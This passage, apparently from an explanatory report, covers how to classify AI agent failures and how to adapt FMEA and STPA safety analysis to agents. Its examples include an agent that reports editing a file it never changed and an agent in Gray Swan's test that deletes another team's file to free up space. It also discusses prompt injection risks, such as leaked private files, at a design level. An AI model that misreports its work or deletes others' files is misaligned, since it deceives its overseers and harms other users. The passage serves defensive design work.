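| An agent gives a figure for snowfall in Chicago without finding the records | The information is missing | Require a source, or let the agent answer that it doesn't know |
| An agent reports editing a file that it never changed | Nothing compares the report with the file | Have ordinary software check the file |

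None of these changes would help much with the other two errors. Letting agents look up documents roughly halved the failure rate in Pitre and colleagues' debates, so retrieval works well when information is missing. It would not help GPT-4 with the cipher, because the question already contained everything the model needed.

The effects of prompt injection have little in common (a leaked passport scan, a deleted file, a misleading summary), and NIST lists it under four different goals. But in every case untrusted text has influenced what the model does, so one design principle applies to all of them.

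Kelly and colleagues began with five broad areas for sorting failures, including questions with a false premise, and tried them on 500 questions. They ran into the same difficulty, because a single question often involved several skills. They then split the areas into 23 narrower abilities and wrote new questions that each tested only one, so that a wrong answer would give them more information about what had gone wrong.

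The word "hallucination" is still useful for warning users or counting complaints, but a designer has to sort those complaints by cause before deciding what to build.

### Looking for failures before release

Engineers in aviation and medicine have long used methods for finding failures before anyone uses a product. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) considers applying two of these methods to machine learning. It traces safety engineering to the Second World War, when military operators recognised that many losses came from avoidable flaws in technology and human factors, as Chapanis found with landing gear switches.

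Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) aims to make a system more reliable. The team lists the parts or steps of the system, how each could fail, and what would follow. In a common version, it then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it is likely to occur and for how hard it is to detect, and multiplies the three. For an agent that finds invoices and e-mails them to the accounts department, a team might write:

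| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses an invoice | 4 | 6 | 5 | 120 |
| Sends a private file to an outsider | 9 | 2 | 6 | 108 |

The scores are invented, but they illustrate a problem with using the method on agents. The missed invoice scores slightly higher, so the team would deal with it first. The occurrence score of 2 for leaking a file may be fair while nobody is attacking. If someone publishes a reliable prompt injection, occurrence could rise to 9 and the product to 486 without any change to the agent. A score based on past frequency doesn't suit a failure that an attacker can cause at will. The team would do better to apply the Rule of Two to the file leak regardless of its score.

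In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a team looks for unsafe states of the whole system rather than focusing on component failures or their likelihood. The team decides which losses are unacceptable and maps who or what controls each part of the system. For each command, the team asks when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, the team works out how each dangerous case could happen.

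STPA suits some agent failures better than FMEA does. When the agent in Gray Swan's test deleted another team's file to free up space, every component worked, so an analyst looking for broken parts could easily miss the failure. An analyst using STPA would ask when deleting a file is unsafe. One answer is "while someone else is using it", which leads to a rule that the agent must get the owner's approval before deleting a file it didn't create. A checker such as CaMeLoT could then enforce the rule.

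Both methods still depend on the analyst to imagine the failure. A list such as MAST could help by supplying examples to consider at each step, much as SHERPA supplies possible errors for each type of action. Researchers could test this by giving two teams the same specification but only one of them the list, then comparing each team's predictions with what goes wrong after release.
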